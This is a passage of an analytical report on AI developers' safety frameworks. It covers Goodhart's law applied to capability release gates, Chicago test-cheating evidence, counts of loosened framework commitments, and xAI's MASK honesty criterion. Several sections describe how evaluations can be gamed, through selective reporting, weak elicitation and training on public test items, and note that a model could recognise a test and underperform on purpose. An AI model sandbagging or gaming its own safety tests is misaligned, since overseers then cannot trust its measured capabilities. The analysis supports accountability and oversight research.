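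Developers can also say that their thresholds have affected products. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the protections before any of its models required them, then released Claude Opus 4 with them in place. OpenAI released Astra only after further testing and with stronger safeguards. These cases count against the most cynical view, that frameworks are merely public relations, but they don't settle the main dispute, because in both cases the company could meet its requirements and still release the model. The critics worry most about requirements that a company can't meet in time.

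For those cases, Karnofsky replies that a rule that is impossible to follow protects no one, because the company will drop it when it applies. Some critics agree, including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought it right to abandon it. He also thought Anthropic should never have published the policy and should answer for breaking its promise. Karnofsky's argument therefore justifies replacing a bad rule, but it doesn't excuse a company for letting people rely on that rule or for waiting until a launch to replace it.

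### What would count against the critics

If the conflict-of-interest argument is right, companies would loosen the rules that would delay a valuable model, while keeping or tightening those that are easy to follow. Revisions and lenient interpretations of the rules would cluster shortly before releases or soon after an awkward test result. Companies would also announce the changes that make them look stricter and say less about the others.

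The other versions of the critics' case predict different outcomes. If Stein-Perlman is right, a company may never need to change its policy's wording, because it can settle each doubtful case in its own favour. Normalisation of deviance implies that companies loosen their thresholds slowly and document the changes openly, while decoupling implies a gap between the written policy and what staff do. Between them, the critics' theories could explain a sudden retreat, a gradual one or no visible change. A critic who switches between them to fit the evidence can never be proved wrong, so each theory needs its own test.

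All of these critics would have trouble explaining a company that left a threshold unchanged, applied it strictly and accepted a long, expensive delay. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for long at significant cost to itself.

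## Why a measure used as a gate tends to lose its meaning

A safety threshold can stop separating dangerous models from safe ones even if the developer never changes it and every tester is honest. A test score is a proxy for danger, and it may track danger closely enough to be useful while nothing depends on it. Once a release depends on the score, people choose, train and test models with it in mind, and they can change the score without changing the danger.

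### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart saw this happen in central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the definition of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other upheavals would have disturbed them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

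At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it to control the thing it describes. His paper behind the remark, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), reviews Britain's troubled experience with a new monetary policy after 1971. He meant the line as a joke and had only a few observations to support it, but later evidence supported it too. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a comparison of developed economies in which the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones in each country. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is stronger than the original, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency.

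Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate their programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell pointed to Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while for a long time politicians had hardly used the census figures.

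Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) points out that Campbell was writing about people who exploit a number. Campbell also claimed that the activity being measured suffers. In one experiment in Texarkana, schools hired contractors to help pupils who were behind, and paid the contractors according to how much test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores misleading and gave the pupils worse teaching.

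Goodhart's law implies that a score will become a worse measure of a model's danger once it decides whether the model is released. Campbell's law implies that the testing may get worse too, because staff who should be finding out what a model can do may start looking for ways to show that it lacks dangerous capabilities. Goodhart also noticed that an authority often wants to show that it has met its own target, and may ignore manipulation to do so. AI developers face the same temptation because they set their own thresholds and run their own tests.

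### Selecting on the score selects on the error

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They start from a simple model of a gate, in which a regulator can't observe what it cares about, so it sets a cut-off on something it can measure and allows whatever scores above it. The same logic applies to a dangerous-capability test, except that an AI system passes by scoring below the cut-off.

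Regressional Goodhart is the most basic type, and it affects every imperfect measure. It follows from a single equation:

score = capability + error

A model's test score depends on its ability and on error, which covers everything else that moves the score, such as an unlucky choice of tasks, a clumsy prompt or a fault in the test software. A model can score low because it is weak or because error lowered its score. A developer that clears models with low scores therefore tends to select both kinds, so on average the cleared models are more capable than their scores suggest.

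If capability and error are independent and both follow a normal bell curve, the average share of a low score's shortfall that comes from error equals the variance of the error (a measure of its spread) divided by the variance of the scores. If the variance of capability is four times that of error, a fifth of the shortfall is error. A model that scores 10 points below the average is then, on average, only 8 points below it in capability.

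The problem grows when testers can choose among several results. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model truly succeeds on 55% of tasks of some dangerous kind, and the developer clears any model that scores below 50%. This model shouldn't pass, but its score on a 100-task test will vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100, or about 5 percentage points. The gate is therefore about one standard error below the model's true success rate, and a single run falls below it about 16% of the time.

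Now suppose the team tries four independent test set-ups and reports the lowest score. The model stays above the gate only if all four scores do, and the probability of that is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about one half. The team has falsified nothing, but a model that should fail the gate now gets through half the time. The rule for reporting matters more here than the model does:

| What the developer reports | Chance that the model falls below the gate |
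|---|---|
| One run | About 16% |
| The lowest of four runs | About 50% |
| The average of four runs | About 2% |
| The highest of four runs | Less than 0.1% |

These figures assume that the four set-ups are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance. If the set-ups share tasks, their errors will be similar and choosing among them will make less difference. If one set-up is worse at bringing out the model's ability, it will probably give the lowest score, and the model will pass more often than the table suggests.

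A team can select results in this way without meaning to. If a model scores 53%, someone checks the test for bugs, finds one and reruns the test. If it scores 49%, the result looks fine and nobody checks. Each check is reasonable, but the team has examined only the results it didn't like.

A capability gate reverses the incentives of an ordinary benchmark. A company that advertises its model's coding score wants the highest number it can honestly report, so it tries many prompts, gives the model good tools and uses plenty of computing time. When the same company tests whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, every improvement in elicitation makes the model harder to release. A mediocre effort is therefore enough to get a convenient result, without anyone doing anything that feels like cheating. A gate that a model passes by scoring well, such as xAI's honesty benchmark, instead rewards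 training the model for the test.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since someone who knows how large the error tends to be can adjust for it using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating an estimate. But an outsider who sees one published score doesn't know whether it was the only attempt or the lowest of twenty, so they can't tell how large the error is likely to be.

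The damage also depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that normally distributed errors cause only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough compared with large differences in the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score can indicate a worse result. Capability tests could have the same problem at the bottom of the scale, because one broken tool can make a strong model score close to zero. The lowest scores, which seem to show that a model is safest, may therefore be the least reliable.

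### Three other ways the link can break

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure is accurate over the range where people first studied it but fails outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the gauge can withstand. An AI developer might find that models which fail short hacking puzzles also fail at real attacks, and base its cut-off on puzzle scores. Later models might have long memories and many copies working together, which could let them carry out a real attack through persistence while still doing badly on the puzzles. The old cut-off would clear them, even though it was right for every model the developer had when setting it. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sudden.

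Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure, or one of its causes, in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher who alters a pupil's marks raises the score without teaching the pupil anything. A developer can do the same with a release gate by training a model to refuse the kinds of question that appear in a biology test. The score falls and the model may be safer for ordinary users, but it still has the knowledge. Removing one dangerous topic from the training data is a harder case, because it may make the model less capable. But if the developer chose the topic because the test covers it, the score will fall further than the danger.

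Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who reacts to the measure and whose goals differ from those of the people who set it. For a release gate, that could be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, or an outside evaluator who wants to be hired again. The best-known example from another industry is Volkswagen's diesel software, which regulators exposed in 2015. In some cars, it recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while a test was running.

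With AI, the model itself could play this part by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers train a model too hard against an imperfect measure, left adversarial Goodhart out of its results because the models it used weren't powerful enough for such strategies. It warned that later systems might be, in which case its findings could stop holding. Better statistics won't solve this problem, because a model that fails on purpose can fail all four runs.

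### The Chicago school tests

Chicago's public schools offer unusually good evidence of what people do when a test becomes a gate. From 1996, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading on a standard multiple-choice exam. If the school didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or move all its staff. From 1997, pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

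Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who cheated on the exam. They had the answers of every pupil in grades three to eight who took it between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets also contained improbable patterns. In some classes, many pupils gave the same run of answers in the middle of the test, or got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they simulated a crude cheat who corrected six answers for half the class.

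Cheating followed the incentives closely. On any single test, Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition flagged cheating in 1.1% of classes. Among classes one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised that rate by 0.43 percentage points, and the rule on moving up a year raised it by about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average, which neither rule was likely to affect, showed no significant change. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils in the second-lowest quarter of the national ability range, who were close enough to the norm for a few extra marks to matter. This happened even though the city didn't dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation during the period.

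In spring 2002 the city let the two economists choose classrooms for a retest. Three to four weeks after the first test, specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version of the exam and guarded the answer sheets closely (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The table shows how much pupils had progressed since the previous spring on each test, in the exam's own units.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
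|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without unusually large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost more than half of their reading gain on a retest within a month. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept almost all of theirs. Randomly chosen classes also kept most of theirs, with an average gain of 12.2 on the retest against 14.5 on the official exam. The official scores had therefore become badly misleading in some classrooms but were still informative in most.

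An early version of the research found that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the rise in Chicago's scores, according to The Chicago Reporter. But Jacob and Levitt cite studies showing that much of the improvement under such policies didn't carry over to other exams in the same skills. Honest teachers who concentrated on what the test covered may therefore have weakened it as a measure of those skills more than cheating did. Jacob and Levitt also list other tactics, noting that some schools gave pupils more calories on test days and that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during exams.

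Supervisors can also take part in gaming a measure. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company, Beta Corp., where workers with low scores on an internal measure called TechMetric faced remedial training and risked losing promotions. A high score brought little benefit beyond avoiding these penalties. Workers learned to game the measure, and managers told those with low scores to seek advice from colleagues who were gaming it heavily. The managers also wanted scores to rise, so they had little reason to ask what the scores meant. This is close to Goodhart's remark about authorities that look away, although the study gives no figures on how common such behaviour is.

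### Which defences carry over to AI

Independent retesting was the most effective defence in Chicago, and it would be easier with AI models than with children. Repeated testing doesn't tire a model, and the first exam doesn't affect its later answers unless someone trains it on the questions. An outside tester can run it thousands of times on new tasks if the developer grants full access and the tester has enough computing time.

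Jacob and Levitt also found that teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. In classes that combined two grades, cheating was 65% less likely, probably because the teacher had to handle two exams with different answers. An AI developer could easily apply both findings by having a team that doesn't report to the people launching the product run the final test, and by using several versions of the test.

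Detecting cheating does less to prevent it when nobody is punished. Before 2002, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which Chicago had disciplined staff for cheating on this exam. The 2002 retests led the city to investigate 29 classrooms, but it could afford to retest no more than 120, and Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in about 200 classrooms each year.

Manheim discusses four further defences: keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random, using several measures, and deciding afterwards which one will count. All of them make it harder to work towards a particular number, but secrecy can also make a system less fair and harder to trust. For AI, much depends on who chooses the decisive test. If a regulator chooses it after a model has been trained, the developer can't prepare for it, but a developer that makes the choice itself can pick a test its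 model happens to pass. Using several measures has the same weakness, because four tests are more reliable than one if all the results must be considered, but less reliable if the company can choose the most convenient.

The comparison with Chicago fails in several ways. The city had thousands of classrooms, so the economists could work out what normal results looked like. A leading AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last. The economists could also check a suspicious score against another exam in the same subject, and teachers know how to measure reading. Nobody has a comparable way to find out whether a model would have helped someone build a weapon.

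Failing a test is also easier than passing one. A pupil who can't read needs help to get a high score, but a tester can lower an AI model's score by giving it less time or worse tools, which leaves no altered answer sheet behind. One of the economists' warning signs might still be useful, because a model that failed on purpose could also miss easy questions while getting harder ones right. But it could avoid this pattern by choosing its mistakes carefully.

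Another difference is that AI companies can change their own thresholds. Chicago's teachers couldn't change the 15% rule, so they could avoid its consequences only by raising scores. An AI company can rewrite its threshold or reinterpret the result, and may find either easier than tampering with a test. If thresholds move often, companies may game the tests less than they would under a rule that no one could change.

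### When a gate keeps working

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the evidence from Chicago doesn't show that every target ruins its measure. A test used as a gate will keep most of its meaning if it closely resembles the act people fear. When the task is almost the dangerous act itself, such as breaking into a faithful copy of a real network, a developer can't easily lower the score without making the model less capable. The score can still be misleadingly low if the model or the tester doesn't really try, so even a realistic test needs strong elicitation.

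How often a model falls below the cut-off by chance also depends on the size of the error relative to the model's distance from the cut-off. In the earlier illustration, a test with 400 tasks would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The model would fall below the cut-off about 2% of the time in a single run, and about 9% of the time if the team reported the lowest of four runs. A larger test protects the gate only if the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance or publishes every result.

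The tester's interests matter just as much. A gate is safer when the tester gains nothing from the result and someone else can repeat the work. Lowering the stakes, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge, also protects the measure, but only by removing much of its power to stop a release. An outside tester can report candidly without the gate losing that power.

Making the cut-off less precise is a more doubtful remedy. Jacob and Levitt suggest that incentives distort behaviour most when a rule sets a sharp cut-off, because a few marks can change the outcome for someone close to it. A holistic judgment like OpenAI's gives developers no exact cut-off to aim at, but it is hard for outsiders to check. A published cut-off with an independent tester distorts behaviour less and is easier to check than a vague cut-off with an internal tester.

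### How to recognise decay in AI tests

AI tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every model scores close to 100% on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, whether or not a release ever depended on it. Developers already report this problem with some of their safety tests. To show that using a test as a gate made it less useful, researchers would need to compare tests used to decide releases with similar tests that are not, much as Goodhart compared the targeted measures of money with the others. If both kinds lose their usefulness at the same rate, improvement in the models is enough to explain the loss.

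Selection by developers should be easier to detect. More scores should fall just below the cut-off than chance would explain. Independent testers who work hard at elicitation should get higher scores than the developer did, with the widest gap for models near the cut-off. A company's models should also look stronger on the benchmarks it advertises than on safety tests of the same skills. Real differences between the tasks could also produce this last pattern, so it would be weak evidence without the others.

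Researchers looking for these signs would need the scores, the cut-offs and a record of every attempt. If outsiders using new tasks and strong elicitation kept reproducing a developer's results, even for models close to the cut-off, that would be good evidence that the gate still worked.

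## Whether revisions have loosened or tightened the rules

Developers keep most of their test records private, but they publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare versions. Developers who are learning should tighten some rules and loosen others, while the critics expect mostly loosening. In *Silent Revision*, the fullest comparison so far, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute found that when companies changed an existing promise, they loosened it about three times in four.

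### How the study counts changes

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including some that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers have revised their frameworks, nineteen times in all, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment. Of the other seven revisions, five are Anthropic's and came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. The last two are Anthropic's revision of March 2025 and Google DeepMind's first revision.

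Zhu defined a commitment as any statement by a company about what it does, will do or may do. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that dealt with the same thing, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. A commitment that appeared only in the newer version counted as an addition. The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries.

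The results cover only material changes, meaning those that alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. They include replacing "will" with "may", but not rewording a sentence without changing its strength.

Zhu also checked whether the company had told its readers about each change, using only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu coded a change as announced if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction, partly announced if it named the rule or type of rule without giving the direction or substance, and silent otherwise. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework but does not show that Microsoft now promised to discuss improvements every twelve months instead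 of every six, so Zhu coded this change as partly announced.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number that the company partly announced, then:

strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M

Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate). The other four revisions are all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

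### What the count found

The table gives Zhu's results for each revision, with the date of the newer version. The second column combines commitments that the company weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
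| OpenAI Beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, second draft, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
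| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) loosened them. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. OpenAI's revision was the most lopsided. The company weakened its 2023 promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

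Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026 is the clearest exception, because the company strengthened more commitments than it loosened and added eleven new ones. Meta's revision strengthened about as many as it loosened and added 57. The third exception, xAI's revision of December 2025, was small, but it shows that rules can become stricter when a company adopts a legal definition. In August, xAI (2025) had focused on requests that risked more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. The December framework (xAI, 2025) adopted the definition in California's new law, which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than fifty people.

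Companies were also vaguer about the changes that made them look worse. On the strict reading, 70% of loosenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. In Google DeepMind's April revision, all six loosenings were silent on this reading, but only two of the ten strengthenings were. On the lenient reading, the overall figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Companies therefore omitted both kinds of change about equally often, but when they mentioned a loosening, they were more likely to name the subject without saying what had happened to the rule. This is milder than concealment, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

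Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these ended a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's redlines show changes better. Zhu separately traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of which weakened the rules. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries did not identify two of them.

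### How much weight the 75% can bear

The headline figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a tightening, loosenings fall to 48% of the changes in the table (230 of 480), so companies tightened their rules slightly more often than they loosened them. (The table contains one more strengthening than is included in the total of 306 in Zhu's text.) But Meta accounts for a third of the additions, and without Meta the share of loosenings rises to 55%. Not every addition tightens the rules either, because Zhu counts a statement that a company "may" do something as a commitment.

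The percentage that includes additions gives a better idea of how much companies now promise, while the one that leaves them out gives a better idea of whether a promise will last until it is needed. For rules that can stop a release, the second matters more, because a new duty to publish a report doesn't replace a lost duty to stop.

Some coding choices also favour the headline finding, but not by enough to overturn it. Fifty-four changes weakened a commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others, and Zhu's rules counted these as weakenings. Excluding them lowers the figure to 70%, and keeping them in the total without counting them as weakenings lowers it to 58%. Only eight commitments moved to another document or to a list of recommendations, and excluding those does not change the figure.

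A more serious concern is that no person other than Zhu coded anything independently, and Zhu both wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. A Claude model made the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. When repeat runs by the model disagreed with the codes, Zhu rechecked 249 entries. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and put the share of loosenings at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. The models may also make the same errors as one another. Their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study, but the coding doesn't seem to have favoured the company, since 88% of the changes to existing commitments in its two traced revisions were coded as loosenings.

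The share of changes that loosened the rules barely moved over the rounds of checking, from 77% to 75%, and the strict silent revision rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because coders found it hard to agree on when a vague changelog line counts as a partial announcement. The finding that most changes loosened the rules therefore deserves more confidence than any precise figure for how often companies made changes without announcing them.

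Even a perfect count would give a trivial change the same weight as a serious one. Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly discussions counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's October 2024 change to its original pause promise. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Under version 2.0, the company instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog. Version 2.2 still required a pause if a model in training matched an existing model that needed ASL-3 security and the company hadn't put that security in place.

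The count also covers much more than release gates. Only 129 of the 480 changes concern thresholds and triggers or the consequences of a test result. The largest single category is governance, with 86. Zhu reports the direction of change for each company but not for each type of rule. The 75% therefore describes safety frameworks as a whole and may not hold for their thresholds, which can only be checked by reading the individual changes.

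### What Google DeepMind and Meta rewrote

Google DeepMind changed its first AI-research threshold in September 2025. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the threshold if it accelerated AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

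The removal of "2x" is the most visible change, but the removal of the dates probably matters more. The "2x" was only an example, and under Zhu's own rules a change to an illustration is immaterial if the rule stays the same. Without the number, DeepMind could even decide that a smaller acceleration was enough. But "historical rates" with no dates lets the company choose the comparison period. If it chose a recent period in which progress was already fast, a model would have to do more to reach the threshold.

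DeepMind also dropped "can" from the definition. The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to bring about the acceleration, and the new one applies only to a model that "has been used" to do so. Taken literally, the new wording no longer requires DeepMind to judge in advance what a model could do. A model would reach the threshold only after AI progress had already sped up, so the threshold couldn't give early warning. DeepMind may not apply the wording so literally, but the new definition allows it to.

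*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores companies' policies against 65 criteria, marked DeepMind down for the same revision. DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare scores before and after. DeepMind merged two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks into a single definition. It had promised to keep its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) up to date, but now said only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk its model added beyond that of competitors' models.

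The researchers found that xAI had removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards in August 2025. It had also changed a promise to notify the police immediately of an imminent threat to a statement that it "may" notify them. They caution that a company can weaken its public text while improving what it does in private, or because it has learned that a rule was badly designed. Unless the company publishes a changelog with reasons, outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies. They contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which loosened the rules a great deal but came with a public argument for the changes.

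This supports Zhu's findings but isn't fully independent of them, because Zhu used some of the same examples to calibrate the coding. It is also one-sided, because the researchers listed only changes that lowered a score. Zhu's count for the same xAI revision includes ten strengthenings and seven additions alongside the seventeen loosenings. Together, the two studies show that the losses were real, but only Zhu's gives an idea of what share of the changes they made up.

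Meta's best-known change loosened its rules less than the wording suggests. Until April 2026, the instruction in Meta's framework for a model that posed a "high" risk, meaning that it would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophe, was "Do not release". The new version replaces this with "Deploy with mitigations". But the old version also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, which implies that Meta could then release the model. The new one allows external deployment only if Meta has strong additional evidence that its protections withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Zhu coded the change as a weakening but noted that it both loosened and tightened the rules. Meta now assumes by default that it will release the model, and it judges the evidence itself, but it must also meet a clearer standard of proof. Meta stated the change plainly in its changelog.

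A less conspicuous edit in March 2025 may have loosened the framework more. Meta replaced the file without changing the version number and removed the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so it no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing systems. Zhu lists this as a material change but left replaced files out of the main count, so the 75% does not include it.

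### xAI's honesty test

xAI once had the kind of rule that critics ask for, with a number that anyone could compare with a published score. In its frameworks of August and December 2025, the company would deploy a model only if it met two criteria. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. Both versions included a plan to add more thresholds.

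In June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both numbers. The company now applies "risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security to each risk and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. The framework refers to risk tiers but doesn't define them. It became stricter in other ways, as xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and makes evaluation a condition of public release. How much xAI gave up by dropping the honesty criterion depends on what MASK measures.

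Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate lying from ignorance. A model that gives a false answer may simply not know the true one, so they compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each test has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.
2. They give the model a realistic task that creates an incentive to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement.
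3. They ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, to find out what the model believes.
4. Another AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them.

The test counts an answer as a lie only if the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them. Dodging the question or having no consistent belief does not count as lying. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest, so the benchmark measures something other than general ability.

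xAI's 50% cut-off on MASK was lax as a release gate. Of the ten models whose lie rates Ren and colleagues list, all but DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's own Grok 2 were already below it in early 2025. The test was also only loosely related to catastrophic risk. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that a model will pursue harmful goals of its own. That is a little too dismissive, since a model that lies readily would be harder to supervise. But MASK mostly tests whether a model will tell a lie that suits its assigned task, and a model could do well on it and still deceive its developers for reasons of its own.

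Because 1,000 of the 1,500 MASK questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, or on close imitations, and lower its score without making it more honest elsewhere. The developer can also lower the score by teaching the model to dodge awkward questions, because evasion doesn't count as lying. Ren and colleagues keep the other 500 questions private to detect such training, but xAI's criterion didn't require a test on those. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK as a set of 1,000 questions, which suggests that the company used the public ones.

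xAI's scores don't look like those of a company training hard for the test. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4, and of 49% with extended reasoning and 46% without for Grok 4.1. The rate rose even though xAI says it trained the model to be honest. Still, a score of 49% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the margin by which Grok 4.1 passed could be due to chance. The automated scoring is also imperfect. It matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples.

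In April 2026 the rate fell to 27% for the next model, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), but xAI used "a modified version" of MASK and didn't explain what it had changed. The card compares this result with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as before, so it's unclear whether both models took the same test. xAI thinks the rate may have improved because the model follows instructions better, which is not the same as being more honest. The company gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with the copies' instructions.

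A developer has too much control over a test's result when it runs the test itself, on public questions that it can modify. Dropping the MASK criterion therefore reduced safety only slightly. But xAI could have lowered the cut-off, switched to the private questions or asked an outsider to run the test. Instead, it chose a standard that nobody outside the company can apply, and it gave no public reason.

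### What the direction of change supports

Companies loosened existing commitments three times as often as they strengthened them, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim that developers are learning. A developer could reply that the early rules were too cautious, but that requires evidence, and neither Google DeepMind nor xAI published any for the thresholds they rewrote. The rules that companies added fit the claim better, because companies that discover new risks should write new rules about them.

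Anthropic and Naver, a South Korean internet company, also replaced numbers with judgement, as Google DeepMind and xAI did. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a rule that called for full testing once a model had four times the effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Naver dropped a rule that called for an early reassessment when performance had increased sixfold. Numbers chosen in haste can be bad proxies, as the MASK criterion was, so a company might drop them because it has learned they don't work well, or because it wants to avoid being caught in a breach. Naver at least announced that it was replacing a single measure of performance with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

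Loosenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards, so the loosening began before the law applied. This doesn't rule out legal caution as a cause, because companies could see the law coming. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework, and that risk gives lawyers a reason to trim promises.

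The critics' case better explains the direction of the revisions, though not every detail. Critics expect companies to loosen burdensome rules and keep easy ones, yet some of the dropped promises would have been easy to keep. Anthropic dropped its list of further capabilities to watch, and OpenAI's commitments no longer include the dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk that was in its 2023 framework. Dropping these promises doesn't suggest that they were blocking a product. It doesn't suggest that the companies were learning either, because a company that expects surprises has good reason to keep looking for them.

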